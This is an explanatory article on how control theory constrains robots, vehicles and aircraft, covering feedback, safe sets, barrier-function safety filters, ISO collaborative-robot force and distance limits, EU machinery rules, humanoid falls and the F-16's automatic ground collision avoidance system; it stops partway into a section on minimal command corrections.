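# Ethical control of autonomous systems: how engineers use control theory to constrain robots and vehicles

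## Feedback, safe sets and moral rules: the basic ideas

Ethical control of autonomous systems is the practice of building limits into robots, vehicles and aircraft so that they stay within physical, legal or moral bounds without a person steering them from moment to moment. A factory arm that slows down when a worker approaches is one example, and an armed drone whose software blocks a strike near a hospital would be another. The methods come from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with measuring what a machine does and correcting it. The ideas about right and wrong come from moral philosophy, and more specifically from *machine ethics*, the study of how machines might follow or reason about ethical principles. The earliest works in machine ethics appeared less than twenty years before Winfield, Michael and colleagues surveyed the field in *Machine Ethics* in the late 2010s.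 By then, engineers had been regulating the speed of steam engines for more than two centuries.

### Watt's governor and the feedback loop

A steam engine slows down when its load increases and speeds up when the load decreases. Around 1788, James Watt's workshop began fitting engines with fly-ball governors to reduce these changes in speed. In a fly-ball governor, the engine spins an upright shaft with two weighted balls on hinged arms. The balls swing outwards as the speed rises, and levers connect them to the steam valve. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* explains that when the load increases, the engine slows, the balls drop, and the levers open the valve wider, which lets in more steam and restores most of the lost speed. Watt had help with the idea. According to Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control*, his partner Matthew Boulton had seen a similar pendulum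 at work on the millstones of the Albion Mill in London.

*Feedback* means measuring what a system does, comparing that with what its user wants, and using the difference to correct the system. The *process* is the thing being controlled, which in Watt's case is the steam engine. The *sensor* measures the process (the balls, whose angle depends on the engine's speed). The *actuator* changes the process (the steam valve). The process and actuator together make up the *plant*. The *controller* turns the sensor's measurement into a command for the actuator, using levers on Watt's engine and software on a modern robot.

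The governor did not recover all of the lost speed because the balls have to stay at a lower angle to keep the valve further open, so the engine settles at a slightly lower speed under load. Nineteenth-century engineers complained that it could moderate but not regulate. Pearson's chapter gives figures for the same effect in a car's cruise control. With the throttle fixed for 65 mph, a 1% uphill grade slows the car by 5 mph. If the controller instead compares the speedometer with 65 and sets the throttle at ten times the difference, the same hill slows the car by about 0.05 mph, though it now runs about 0.6 mph too slow even on the flat. A bigger multiplier shrinks both errors, but past some point the controller repeatedly overcorrects. Governors had a related problem that engineers called hunting, in which the speed kept swinging up and down. In 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked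 out mathematically when a governor settles.

A feedback loop also corrects only what its sensor measures. The textbook retells a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. His supervisor found him holding the thermometer under the cold tap while the batch overheated.

### Wiener's warning and Ashby's law

In 1948 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named the study of such loops cybernetics and defined it as the study of "control and communication in the animal and the machine". The word comes from the Greek for helmsman. "Governor" has the same root, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin later used it for the "ethical governor" he proposed for armed robots. According to Glanville's *Cybernetics and Ethics*, early cyberneticians compared a system's behaviour with a goal and adjusted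 the system until the difference went away. The goal came from the observer, and nothing in the loop checks whether it is a good one.

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues that people can lose effective control of machines, mainly because machines can act faster than people can follow. By then, a checkers program could beat its author after 10 to 20 hours of play, and Wiener thought such machines had already escaped their makers' effective control. People correct machines through feedback, by seeing something going wrong and stepping in. If the machine acts too fast, they may have an off switch but not know when to press it. Wiener compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he receives no signals about where his legs are. In such cases, he wrote, people had better make sure beforehand that "the purpose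 put into the machine" is the one they want.

Norbert Wiener's best-known illustration is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The example illustrates a feedback loop that works correctly towards the wrong goal better than it illustrates the danger of speed, since six months is long enough for the owner to notice the surplus. The distinction matters because engineers have since found a decent answer to the speed problem, which is to add a second machine that can intervene when a person would be too slow. The problem of purpose remains, because somebody still has to specify what the second machine should prevent.

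The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who wrote the classic introduction to cybernetics in 1956, formulated the *law of requisite variety*, under which a regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances to counter. Suppose a small robot rolls down the middle of a corridor, and bumps in the floor sometimes push it 10 cm to one side. The cells show where the robot ends up.

| Disturbance | Steer 10 cm right | Hold straight | Steer 10 cm left |
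|---|---|---|---|
| Push 10 cm left | on centre | 10 cm left | 20 cm left |
| No push | 10 cm right | on centre | 10 cm left |
| Push 10 cm right | 20 cm right | 10 cm right | on centre |

With all three responses the robot can finish on centre every time. Take away the last column and it cannot: whatever it does, the three disturbances lead to at least two different finishing positions. Leave it only "hold straight" and every push shows up in full. In general, if one response to two different disturbances always gives two different results, the number of outcomes cannot fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the formula as

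V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the variety of outcomes, disturbances and responses (counted in logarithms, so that division becomes subtraction). K stands for buffering, the variety that the surroundings soak up without any action by the regulator. In a corridor so wide that 10 cm makes no difference, the robot has no need to steer at all. For this reason Principia Cybernetica Web rejects the popular version of the law that leaves K out, and offers the bacterium as a counterexample: it copes with a complicated world by moving about at random either more or less.

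Later work has continued to draw on the law, including Mick Ashby's "ethical regulator theorem", but Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called it a "limited tautology" that can lead designers to overlook options. The charge of tautology seems fair, since the table only involves counting. Counting responses is still useful, because a robot that can only respond to emergencies by stopping will stop even when that is the wrong thing to do.

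### One robot in a corridor

A larger robot delivers supplies along a hospital corridor that ends in a wall. It travels at up to 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, and its designers want it never to come within half a metre of the wall. Limits like this, on speed, distance, force or position, make up the *safety envelope* within which the robot may operate. Its main controller, called the *nominal controller*, carries out the task by planning the route and setting the speed. This controller may be complex, learned from data or unverified.

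The *safe set* consists of the states that the designers count as acceptable, where a state is a position together with a speed. A careful designer includes only states in which the robot can keep obeying the rules. Including every state at least half a metre from the wall would be a mistake, because some of those states lead to a collision. A robot 1.5 metres from the wall and moving towards it at full speed is breaking no rule, but it needs 2 metres to stop (the speed squared, divided by twice the braking rate). Even under full braking, it hits the wall at 1 metre per second. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial with roots in the US Air Force, makes the same point with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It calls the set of all states that break no rule the constraint set, and keeps "safe set" for the part of it in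 which the system can remain. Usage varies, and *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses "safe set" for the larger set.

For this robot, the smaller set is easy to calculate by subtracting the stopping distance from the distance to the half-metre line. At 1.5 metres from the wall and full speed, that gives 1 − 2 = −1, and a negative number means that the robot can no longer stop in time. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses the same form: a plain distance minus a non-negative correction for the robot's dynamics. With turning robots and moving obstacles, the correction takes too long to compute for each new scene, so a neural network learns it in advance.

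*Forward invariance* is the property that a system which starts in a set never leaves it. Hobbs and colleagues stress that it belongs to the machine and its controller together, since a robot without a controller has no such property. One common way to obtain it uses a *control barrier function*, written h, which measures the remaining margin. The controller must keep

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive number that the designer picks. In words, the margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what remains of it. With γ at 0.5 per second, the robot may approach the line at 2 metres per second when it is 4 metres away, at 1 when it is 2 metres away, and at 0.5 when it is 1 metre away. It goes on slowing and never crosses. The braking this takes never exceeds the 1 metre per second squared that the brakes can deliver, which is why 0.5 is a sensible value and 5 would be a reckless one.

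A *supervisory controller* is a second controller that monitors the first and can block, alter or replace its commands. A *safety filter* is a supervisory controller that changes a command only when the command would take the system out of the safe set. Two metres from the line, this robot's filter passes a command of 0.8 metres per second unchanged but reduces a command of 1.5 to 1. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) divides a filter into a monitor that measures the margin, a fallback, and a rule for intervening. Some filters switch entirely to the fallback, while others, like this robot's, substitute the nearest permitted command.

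For Hobbs and colleagues, the filter's main attraction is that its guarantee does not depend on the nominal controller. That controller can be a neural network or a human operator, and engineers can update it without verifying the filter again. The drawback is some needless braking. Suppose the nominal controller is about to turn the robot into a side room well before the wall. A filter that checks only whether the robot could brake in a straight line will slow it anyway. Kim and colleagues identify judging safety by the backup manoeuvre, rather than by what the nominal controller would have done, as a main source of excess caution.

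The guarantee also applies only to the model, which may not match real conditions. If a wet floor halves the braking rate, the robot needs 4 metres to stop from full speed. Three metres from the line, a filter that still assumes a dry floor computes a margin of plus 1 metre, when the true margin is minus 1 metre. Published proofs depend on similar assumptions. *Barrier-State-Based Safe Navigation in Complex Environments Using Look-Ahead Safety Corridors* (2026) proves that a robot stays inside its corridor, provided the corridor itself stays clear.

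A *hard constraint* is a limit that the system may not break, whatever it would gain elsewhere. A *soft constraint* is one that it may break for a stated, usually large, penalty. Suppose the designers add a hard rule that the robot keep 1 metre from everybody, and two people walk towards it from opposite ends of the hospital corridor until each is 0.8 metres away. No position between them satisfies the rule for both. This is *infeasibility*, a situation in which no available action satisfies every hard constraint, and an optimiser with only hard constraints returns no answer. *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) handles a similar conflict, between limits concerning obstacles and unexplored space, by relaxing both limits by the same amount, with a penalty that grows with the square of that amount. In the corridor, this would leave the robot midway, 20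 cm too close to each person. If each person had a separate penalty, the robot would end up nearer to the person with the smaller one, so the penalty weights would settle who bears more of the risk.

The last term is *fallback*, the action a system takes when normal operation must end, such as stopping, pulling up or returning to base. Stopping suits a wheeled robot, but a walking robot may fall over if it stops in mid-stride, so *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) predicts from each state whether an emergency stop would be safe. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) points out that a poor fallback also restricts movement, because the filter has to intervene often and confine the system to a smaller set of states. Even a fallback that meets every limit the designers have written so far can cause problems, as when a delivery robot stops across a fire exit.

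### Moral rules and ethical agents

Suppose the robot is carrying blood to an operating theatre, and a visitor who does not hear it is standing in the way. It could push past, bruising the visitor. *Consequentialism* is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its results, so a consequentialist compares the bruise with the patient's need. *Deontology* is the view that some duties and prohibitions are not based solely on results, and a deontologist may hold that nobody should use force on a bystander to benefit someone else. That prohibition is a *moral constraint*, a limit on what an agent may do even when breaking it would bring a better result.

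A moral constraint closely resembles a hard constraint, since neither gives way to a gain elsewhere. It is therefore surprising that Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot* finds consequentialist ethics practicable for a robot and deontological ethics much harder even to think about building. A rule such as "never within a metre of a person" is easy to program because a sensor can measure distance. A duty that mentions consent is harder, because no sensor measures consent and the duty has no obvious translation into positions and speeds.

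The philosopher James Moor proposed the usual scheme for classifying machines ethically, which distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent. An *ethical-impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Examples in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (Moor, 2009) include a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot jockeys that reduced the exploitation of children in Qatar's camel races. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount or a cockpit alarm that sounds near the ground. An *explicit ethical agent* can process ethical information about varied situations and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, and ordinary human adults are the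 standard example.

The corridor robot with its filter is an implicit agent, though the significance of this label is disputed. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, conceded that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that the weaker kinds are not agents at all. Examples in Winfield (2025), *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, lend some support to this view, since they include a kitchen knife as an ethical-impact agent and the blunt plastic knife from an airline meal as an implicit one.

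Critics also complain that the supposedly ethical robots built so far are merely "safety plus", ordinary safety engineering with a wider scope. Winfield and colleagues reply that intention makes an act ethical, and that although robots have no intentions, their designers do. That argument would apply equally to the airline knife. Still, they are right to look to the people behind the machine, since any moral content in its limits comes from a person or an institution.

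For any machine of this sort, one can ask which bounds are only physical, which carry a moral judgement, and who made that judgement. In the corridor, the 2-metre stopping distance follows from the speed and the brakes, whatever anyone's values. The half metre from the wall protects the plaster. The metre around people carries a moral judgement, because somebody weighed a visitor's fright or injury against the number of deliveries in a day, and could have chosen two metres. Even the braking rate involves a choice between the figure for a dry floor and the figure for a wet one. One cannot tell from the number in the software whether an engineer working alone, a standards committee or the hospital made that choice.

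## Robot arms that slow down or stop near people

Most of the limits on a robot arm that works beside people come from ISO 10218, a safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Factories therefore have less choice than the hospital, which could have set any distance between its corridor robot and visitors.

For decades the main protection was a fence, but workers sometimes climbed over it. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes the death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, in 1981. Unhooking the fence would have cut the robot's power, but Urada climbed over it, and the arm crushed him while colleagues who did not know the controls watched. In 1984 an American die-casting operator crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal and was crushed by the back end of the robot, which he had apparently thought was safe.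 A *collaborative* application has no fence and instead makes the robot respond to the person.

The detailed rules for this appeared in 2016 in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbed them, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*. Part 1 of ISO 10218 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the firms that install a robot for a particular job. In its summary of Part 1, ISO (2025) calls the robot an "incomplete machine", which is sensible because an arm that is harmless with a foam gripper is dangerous with a knife.

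### Keeping a distance

Under *speed and separation monitoring*, a sensor such as a laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest person, and the robot has to slow down or stop before that distance falls below a required minimum:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second (v_h) towards an arm that is moving towards them at 1.0 metre per second (v_r). The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react (T_r) and another 0.3 seconds to stop (T_s). The person keeps walking and covers 0.64 metres in those 0.4 seconds. The arm moves 0.10 metres before its brakes act and another 0.15 metres while stopping (B).

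The last two terms allow for the sensor's limits. C is the intrusion allowance, which is how far part of a body can reach into the protected area before the sensor detects it. A scanner that sweeps at ankle height, for instance, misses an outstretched hand. Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If C and Z together come to 0.3 metres, the required distance is 1.19 metres.

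A slower arm needs less room. The right-hand column assumes the same brakes at half the speed.

| Distance in metres | Arm at 1.0 m/s | Arm at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel until the arm has stopped | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Arm's travel before braking | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Arm's stopping distance | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Intrusion and sensing allowances | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Required distance | 1.19 | 0.79 |

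The arm can keep working at half speed while someone stands a metre away. Many installations switch between full speed, reduced speed and a stop as a person crosses fixed zones, whereas a barrier-function filter would adjust the speed continuously. Either system must react quickly. At full speed, each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 0.26 metres to the required distance, because the person and the arm both keep moving.

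The formula has two weak points. First, when the system does not measure how fast people are moving, the formula usually assumes 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. Somebody running at 3 metres per second would need 1.75 metres of separation, so a factory that uses the usual figure relies on its workers not to run. Second, the sensor has to detect the person in time. If a worker steps out from behind a pallet 0.8 metres from the arm and keeps walking towards it, the two will meet before the arm stops. Changing the controller's settings cannot fix this, so the integrator has to move the pallet or the scanner.

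### Limiting the force of a contact

Some jobs need a person and a robot to work within reach of each other, for example when they assemble the same part. *Power and force limiting* lets the robot touch the person but limits how hard. ISO/TS 15066 sets limits for each region of the body on force (in newtons) and on pressure (force per unit of area, which is higher under a sharp edge than a flat one). A robot may press on a trapped hand with at most 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. The limit for the face is 65 newtons. The limits double for a brief bump in which the body part can move away, except for the head.

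To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the body part as a spring. The energy of the collision goes into compressing it, so

½μv² = F²/2k, and therefore v = F/√(μk)

where F is the permitted force, k the stiffness of the body part and v the highest permitted speed. The term μ is the *reduced mass*, which combines the mass of the robot with that of the body part (their product divided by their sum). ISO/TS 15066 counts half of the arm's moving mass plus its load. An arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load therefore counts as 12 kilograms.

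ISO/TS 15066 gives the hand a mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre. With the doubled limit of 280 newtons for a bump, the arm may move at about 1.35 metres per second. The chest has the same force limit and is softer, at 25,000 newtons per metre, but the permitted speed there is only about 0.58 metres per second because the chest has 40 kilograms behind it and does not get knocked aside as the hand does. For a hand pinned against a table, which cannot move aside either, the same calculation with the undoubled limit and the arm's full 12 kilograms gives about 0.15 metres per second, even before counting any push from the motors. Much of the integrator's work is therefore removing places where the arm could trap somebody.

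The pressure limits come from experiments at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a flat metal tip, 1.4 centimetres square, against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults, increasing the pressure until each volunteer signalled that it had begun to hurt. ISO/TS 15066 set its limits at the 75th percentile of the readings. Taken literally, this means three in four volunteers already felt pain at that pressure, so contact at the limit would hurt most people slightly. It should not injure them, since pain normally begins well before tissue damage. The force limits came from a separate review of earlier literature. The doubling for brief bumps is a rougher rule, and researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute in Magdeburg have since swung pendulums into volunteers to measure such impacts directly.

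The volunteers in Mainz agreed to the pain themselves, but national standards bodies accepted the limits on everyone else's behalf by voting in an ISO committee. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, published by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in a related ISO group, lists the participants as manufacturers, safety engineers and technical experts. Unions can seek seats on national committees, but nobody asks the individual workers beside the arms how much pain is acceptable.

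Setting the threshold at pain rather than injury was cautious, but the limits are still a moral judgement in the sense of the previous section, because the committee weighed small hurts against useful work. The limits also don't account for fright. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, goes further and requires manufacturers to address the psychological stress of working with a machine as well as the risk of contact.

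### Why the safety function has its own hardware

An arm's main controller plans paths, runs the customer's programs and may take commands from a neural network. Its software changes often, and any change can introduce a fault, so manufacturers put the safety function, which checks speed, distance or force and stops the arm, on separate circuits. Typically, two processors use their own sensor readings and compare results, and the robot stops if they disagree. A common requirement is *performance level d*, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years) of continuous running.

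Certification is the other reason for the separation. An assessor can examine a small, fixed design thoroughly and, as with the safety filters Hobbs and colleagues describe, does not have to repeat the work each time the main controller changes.

Under the Machinery Regulation, a fault in the control system's hardware or logic must not lead to a hazardous situation, and if part of a protective device fails, the moving parts must stop or be unable to start. Simple equipment can achieve this for an arm bolted to the floor. Springs clamp the brakes on the joints as soon as the power goes off, so the arm reaches its safe state without any computation.

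### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

Stopping can do harm even with a fixed arm. If the arm has trapped somebody's hand, locking the brakes keeps the hand trapped, and a gripper that opens when it loses power drops its load. Vehicles have a similar problem. In 2023, a robotaxi injured a pedestrian with a manoeuvre meant to bring it to a safe stop. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that interrupting a physical action can create new risks, and recommends withdrawing a robot's permission to act at random moments during testing and comparing its behaviour with an approved plan for ending the task.

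The problem is most severe for a humanoid robot, because it needs power to stay upright. If a humanoid that weighs 60 kilograms and stands 1.7 metres tall falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.85 metres, it releases about 500 joules, some 80 times the energy of the 12-kilogram arm at 1 metre per second. It can also hit somebody 1.7 metres away. A humanoid that kept the 1.19-metre separation from the earlier example and then cut its power could therefore fall on the person it had stopped for.

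Instead of cutting power immediately, a two-legged robot could stand still with the power on, or kneel before switching off. Both options require the balancing software to keep working during the emergency, which makes that software part of the safety function. This removes much of the benefit of separate hardware, because a simple circuit can cut the power to a motor but cannot keep the robot balanced.

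Under the Machinery Regulation, a normal stop ends with the energy to the actuators cut off, but a machine may also make an "operational stop" with the power on if it monitors and maintains the stopped condition. An emergency stop must not create additional risks and may trigger protective movements. Loss of power is harder to deal with, because an interruption of the supply must not lead to a hazardous situation either. Where the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet, the manufacturer must come as close as possible. In control terms, this is a hard constraint that can be relaxed when it is infeasible, but the Regulation does not specify the penalty term an optimiser would need.

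IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional association, found that most existing standards assume robots that are fixed or stable without active balancing. ISO gave a similar reason for proposing a new standard, ISO 25785-1. It noted that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines. The new standard is to cover legged and wheeled robots that, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and a later Part 2 will cover how integrators use such robots.

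ISO 25785-1 was a working draft in June 2025, according to ISO, and by mid-2026 it had become a committee draft open for consultation. Novanta gives a three-year timetable starting in July 2025, which suggests publication around mid-2028. Companies using humanoids in late 2026 therefore do so without a finished standard, and *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* notes that these users bear the risk of injury and damage from falls. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that a Chinese programme aims to be able to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026. The proposed standards are due by 2028, and the draft plan includes some on ethical requirements and social impact.

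### Safety functions that change themselves

An arm might learn that workers nearly always step back when it approaches, and shorten its separation distance to save time. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, prohibits this. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation.

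The Regulation adds three requirements for control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour. They must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Software-based safety systems must also record data on their safety decisions. The manufacturer keeps this data for a year, only to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies, so the requirement gives an injured worker no right to see it.

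Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an outside body must always assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour, as the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) confirms. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that manufacturers' associations asked for a delay of at least 24 months, partly because nobody had settled what this category covers. The European Trade Union Confederation objected, and in early 2026 the associations dropped that part of their request without giving a reason. The category's scope is unclear because a neural network that engineers train once and then freeze, such as a monitor that predicts whether a humanoid can stop safely, does not obviously evolve.

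Until July 2026, machines with high-risk AI were subject to both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. That month, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover matters such as risk management, data governance and the reporting of serious incidents.

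Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* argues that the change temporarily leaves machines without an equivalent set of AI rules. This is true of data governance and bias, for which the Machinery Regulation has no comparable provisions yet. But the same amending law also postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, so machinery would have had to wait even without the change. The existing safety requirements, including the ban on hazardous changes to a machine's own rules, still apply in the meantime, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) stresses. The British government expects relatively few machines to meet the high-risk test for now.

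## Aircraft that override dangerous commands

An aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its fallback must be a manoeuvre, whereas a robot arm bolted to the floor reaches its safe state when its brakes lock. Engineers have taken two approaches to overriding a pilot's dangerous commands. One is a switch, which leaves the pilot in full control until the last moment and then takes over completely. The other is a minimal correction, which begins earlier but changes the pilot's command only as far as safety requires. The pilot is the nominal controller in both approaches.

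### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The best-known system for overriding dangerous commands in aircraft is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter. Lockheed Martin developed it with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, and the US Air Force has used it since 2014. It is meant to prevent crashes in which pilots fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, fixated on a target or unconscious. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths in Air Force statistics.

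Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes how a jet's computer prevented a crash. A student pilot passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, and his jet fell from over three miles up to below 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted "recover" over the radio. The student had less than four seconds left before impact. A warning would have been useless, because pilots who black out in this way are unconscious for 12 seconds on average and need another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). The computer rolled the jet upright and made it climb at 5 g. The instructor didn't learn that the computer had started the recovery until he watched the cockpit recording.

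The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details* documents an open-source version for civil aircraft, which works in much the same way:

1. The aircraft carries a digital map of ground heights and uses satellite navigation to find its place on the map. Early systems measured the ground with radar or lidar instead, which gave a less complete picture.
2. The computer constantly predicts the path that the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. This differs from extending the current path, since a jet in a steep dive may still have plenty of room to pull out.
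3. For each point on the predicted path, the computer looks up the highest ground nearby and adds a buffer of a couple of hundred feet. The buffer covers errors in the position, the map and the prediction, as well as the height lost while the computer is working.
4. If the path dips into the buffer, the computer checks its own sensors for faults and then starts the recovery. On the F-16 this means rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g.
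5. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, the computer returns control to the pilot. The pilot can also override it.

Suppose an F-16 dives at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second. Pulling up at 5 g, it follows a curve with a radius of about a kilometre and loses roughly 300 metres of height before it levels out. If it takes a second to roll upright first, it loses another 140 metres. With a 60-metre buffer, the computer has to act about 500 metres above the ground. A system that first warned the pilot and allowed two seconds for a response would have to issue the warning almost 300 metres higher, where a pilot on a bombing run may be diving on purpose.

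A fighter has enough thrust to rely on a single recovery manoeuvre. Small civil aircraft climb poorly but turn tightly, so the open-source version predicts three escape paths: straight up, up to the left and up to the right. It waits until terrain blocks all three, then flies the one that stayed open longest. The safe set is therefore every state from which at least one escape path clears the ground. Each extra manoeuvre enlarges this set, which illustrates Ashby's point about the number of responses.

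### Why avoiding the ground comes last

Auto GCAS has three requirements, in order of priority. The first is to do no harm, which means the system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger. The second is not to interfere with low-level flight, ground attack, air combat or close formation. The third is to prevent collisions.

Because of this order of priorities, the computer switches itself off if the sensor that measures which way up the aircraft is may be unreliable, since pulling up while upside down would fly the jet into the ground. If the evidence of an imminent crash is weak, the computer waits. Avoiding the ground is therefore not a hard constraint for Auto GCAS, because in some conditions the computer will not act to prevent a crash.

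Putting "do no harm" above rescue resembles deontology, because many deontologists hold that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and the computer is designed to do nothing rather than risk a harmful pull-up. A consequentialist could also accept the ranking, since the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* justifies it mostly by its results. Pilots turn off systems that keep interfering, and those systems then can't prevent crashes. Needless pull-ups may also distract or disorient a pilot.

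The second requirement also contains a judgement about what the aircraft is for. A jet that never flew below 500 metres would be less likely to hit a hill, but it would be worse at attacking ground targets. The Air Force accepted some extra risk to its pilots so that the jet could attack those targets more effectively, and the terrain map contains no information about this trade-off.

### Thirteen pilots and twelve aircraft

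Auto GCAS nearly did not enter service. It was working by the early 1990s, but the programme stopped after a review of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, re-examined the data and found that they left out the number of hours flown. After adding those hours, he concluded that most pilots killed in fighter and attack aircraft died because they reacted too slowly or could not react at all. He estimated that every dollar spent on the system would save 65 dollars' worth of aircraft. By the autumn of 2010, testers had flown 103 flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures, according to Airman Magazine.

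On 2 December 2026, Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system. He credited it with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, the latest count, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The number of pilots saved already exceeds the Air Force's original forecast, which was 10 lives and more than 14 aircraft over the remaining life of its F-16 fleet.

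Lockheed may be repeating an old number, because The Aviationist reports that in 2022 the Air Force was already counting 12 F-16s as saved, along with three F-22s. An earlier count in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* was 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Each "save" also depends on a judgement that the pilot would not have recovered alone. That is harder to judge for a disoriented pilot who might have looked at the instruments in time than for an unconscious student four seconds from the ground, though even the student woke up during the pull-up and added to it.

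The laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this type. Some of the rest will happen when the computer lacks the information it needs. In December 2020, a National Guard F-16C crashed into a Michigan forest at night, killing its pilot. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) attributes the crash to spatial disorientation and lists degraded satellite navigation as a contributing factor, because the pilot was troubleshooting it shortly before the crash. Lockheed expected to begin equipping older National Guard F-16s with Auto GCAS only that year, so the crash is not evidence that the system failed. But any system that must locate a jet on a map will have difficulty when the jet loses its satellite signal.

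The US Navy's Super Hornets and Growlers have a system that warns of terrain but leaves the pilot to avoid it. In its 2026 budget request, the Navy acknowledged that an automatic version could have prevented several fatal crashes over two decades. The Navy will now begin installing one, according to Aviation Week.

### Simplex and runtime assurance

In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a general form of this switch called the *Simplex architecture*. A decision module chooses between a complex controller that performs well and a simple controller that engineers have verified. It switches to the simple controller when the system is about to leave the region from which that controller can recover. Sha's group wanted to let engineers upgrade control software without shutting the plant down. They reasoned that a bad upgrade would do no damage if the simple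 controller could always take over.

Auto GCAS follows the Simplex pattern. The pilot is the complex controller, the pull-up autopilot is the simple one, and the decision module compares the recovery path with the terrain. A typical Simplex design calculates in advance the states from which the simple controller can recover. Auto GCAS cannot do that for all terrain, so it checks during flight whether recovery is still possible. *Runtime assurance*, the subject of the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues, is a broader term for any supervisor that keeps a system safe during operation, including filters that adjust a command instead of replacing it.

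*Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, shows why engineers wanted to go beyond switching. In its example, a motor balances a 2-kilogram pendulum upright. The pendulum may lean up to 17 degrees, but the motor is too weak to raise it from a standstill at more than about 9 degrees. For six seconds, the nominal controller pushes at full torque one way and then the other. A switching filter keeps the pendulum within the limits, but near the edge of the safe set it switches rapidly between the nominal controller and the safety controller. This rapid switching, called *chattering*, wears out real motors.

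The filter was also too cautious. Based on the example's numbers, its safe set covers only about 17% of the combinations of angle and speed that the rules permit, while the largest possible safe set covers roughly half. Auto GCAS largely avoids chattering by completing its recovery before it gives control back. That is acceptable in an emergency that a pilot may never experience, but it would be intolerable for a pilot who wanted to fly along a boundary for ten minutes.

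### Changing a command as little as possible

The minimal correction uses the control barrier function from the corridor robot. The general version starts from a model of how the system moves:

x′ = f(x) + g(x)u

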